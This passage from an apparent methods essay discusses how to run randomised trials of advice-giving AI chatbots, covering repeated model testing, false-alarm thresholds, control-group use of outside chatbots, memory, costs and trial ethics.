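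A better remedy is a standing protocol that tests a new model about every six months, with the same trial arms, questionnaires and margin. Each model would need its own comparison groups, recruited in the same months as the people who use it, because people's use of AI outside the trial will change over time. Researchers could publish the results for knowledge and congruence within weeks and add those for well-being later.

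Repeated testing produces more false alarms. If ten ineffective models each had a 5% chance of a significant result, the chance that at least one appeared to have an effect would be about 40%. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a stricter threshold of 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, which would reduce that chance to about 5%. Keeping the same power would require a sample about 70% larger.

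Researchers might hope to save money by reusing data from earlier trials. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for models that identify high-risk patients. When the old and new models flag the same patient, researchers reuse data from the earlier trial. They recruit new patients only when the new model flags someone the old one did not. In simulated trials of breast cancer screening, this reduced recruitment by 46.6%.

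The method suits models that give a yes-or-no answer, but two conversations about resigning can reach the same recommendation and differ in almost everything else. Nercessian and colleagues also assume that a model affects patients only through the decisions it prompts. A conversation can comfort or upset people whatever the model recommends, so a trial that reused data in this way would assume that the effect it was meant to measure doesn't exist.

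### When the control group uses a chatbot anyway

Akbulut and colleagues cite surveys in which about a quarter of American adults and more than half of British adults reported using AI every day. Many people in the no-chat group would therefore ask a chatbot about their decision, and people whose session was about gardening might too.

If people in the no-chat group get good advice elsewhere, researchers could declare the two groups equal even though the advice worked. Suppose advice raises well-being by 0.15 SD, but 40% of the no-chat group get equally good advice from other sources. The difference between the groups falls to 0.09 SD, which is within the equivalence margin of 0.1 SD.

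It is better to let participants use outside chatbots as they normally would and to record that use. A ban would be hard to enforce, and the comparison would no longer be with people's usual sources. Hróbjartsson and colleagues say that a protocol should specify which other care participants may receive during a trial, and outside chatbot use counts as such care. A short weekly question would be enough for most people, and some might agree to share their chat history. Akbulut and colleagues adjusted for outside AI use and found that their results held. This adjustment is a useful check, but it shouldn't replace the main analysis, because the assigned chat may itself affect how much people use other chatbots.

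Another remedy is randomised encouragement. Researchers would give a random half of the volunteers free access to a good model and reminders to use it for their decision, and leave the others alone. The difference in outcomes between the halves would measure the effect of the offer in ordinary life. Dividing that difference by the difference in the share of people who used the model would estimate the effect of using it, provided the offer affected outcomes only through use. But if everyone with the offer used the model and 40% of the others did too, the trial would need about 2.8 times as many people to estimate that effect as precisely as if none of the others had used it. Encouragement suits a study of access to AI, while the five-group design is better for separating advice from conversation.

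### Repeated use and varied replies

A single chat poorly reflects how people use an adviser. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, people felt increasingly understood by the flattering and neutral chatbots over three weeks, even though the chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations. A trial could let people return several times before their deadline. The number of visits may depend on how the chats go, so the main analysis should not adjust for it.

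Memory complicates a trial because each person's chatbot gradually becomes different. Researchers can fix the rules for what it stores, even though the contents vary. Akbulut and colleagues' memory group was 0.35 SD less inclined to take the advice after the first session than the group without personalisation, although the model had nothing to remember yet. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the instructions to personalise may have caused the difference. To test memory itself, a separate trial could turn it on or off at random and keep everything else the same, including those instructions.

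Replies would vary between people even without memory. A randomised trial can handle this because the treatment is the model and its instructions, and the result is an average over the conversations they produce, but the trial can't show which sentence helped. Replies may also vary less than expected. *Deflecting the Value Compass* found that replies from the same model to different people had an average similarity of 0.88 to 0.90, where 1 is the maximum, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for people's own messages. But replies can share a topic and tone and still recommend opposite things, so researchers should run a sample of the written accounts through the model many times and count how often the recommendation changes.

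### Cost, delay and withholding advice

To have 874 people per group at follow-up, the trial would need to recruit about 5,200 people, assuming the same 15.7% dropout as in Ibrahim and colleagues' chat groups. That is fewer than the 6,474 in the larger version of the hobbies trial. At Luettgau and colleagues' rates, an hour for the first session and an hour of follow-up would cost £30 per person, or about £156,000 before staff and fees.

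Having an adviser write a knowledge test for every participant would add a lot to the cost, but testing a random 200 people per group would be enough to detect a difference in knowledge of 0.28 SD. If each test took an adviser half an hour at £40 an hour, this would cut the cost of writing the tests from about £104,000 to £20,000. Researchers could also drop both hobby groups and recruit about 3,100 people. They could still separate the effect of advice from the effect of discussing a problem, but they couldn't tell whether an unpleasant topic had hidden a benefit in the hobbies trial.

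Delay is harder to avoid. A trial with a six-month follow-up takes at least that long, and the company may have retired the model by the end. The results could still be useful if they depend more on how people respond to advice than on the model. The larger hobbies trial gives some reason to hope they do, because its results were similar across three models. Even so, results for an old model can't establish that a new one is safe.

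Listening to someone's troubles and deliberately withholding help would be ethically hard to justify if researchers knew that the advice worked, but the evidence so far doesn't show that. People in every group could still ask a friend, a professional or another chatbot for advice. Levitt's experiment arguably intruded more, because it urged people to follow a coin toss on whether to leave a partner or a job.

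Every version of the chatbot should direct anyone who mentions chest pain or suicide to emergency care, and that person should stay in their original group for the analysis. An independent committee should review harms during the trial and be able to stop it. Afterwards, researchers could offer the advice version to everyone who wants it, but they should tell participants at the start not to wait for it, because someone who expects advice in six months may put off the decision.
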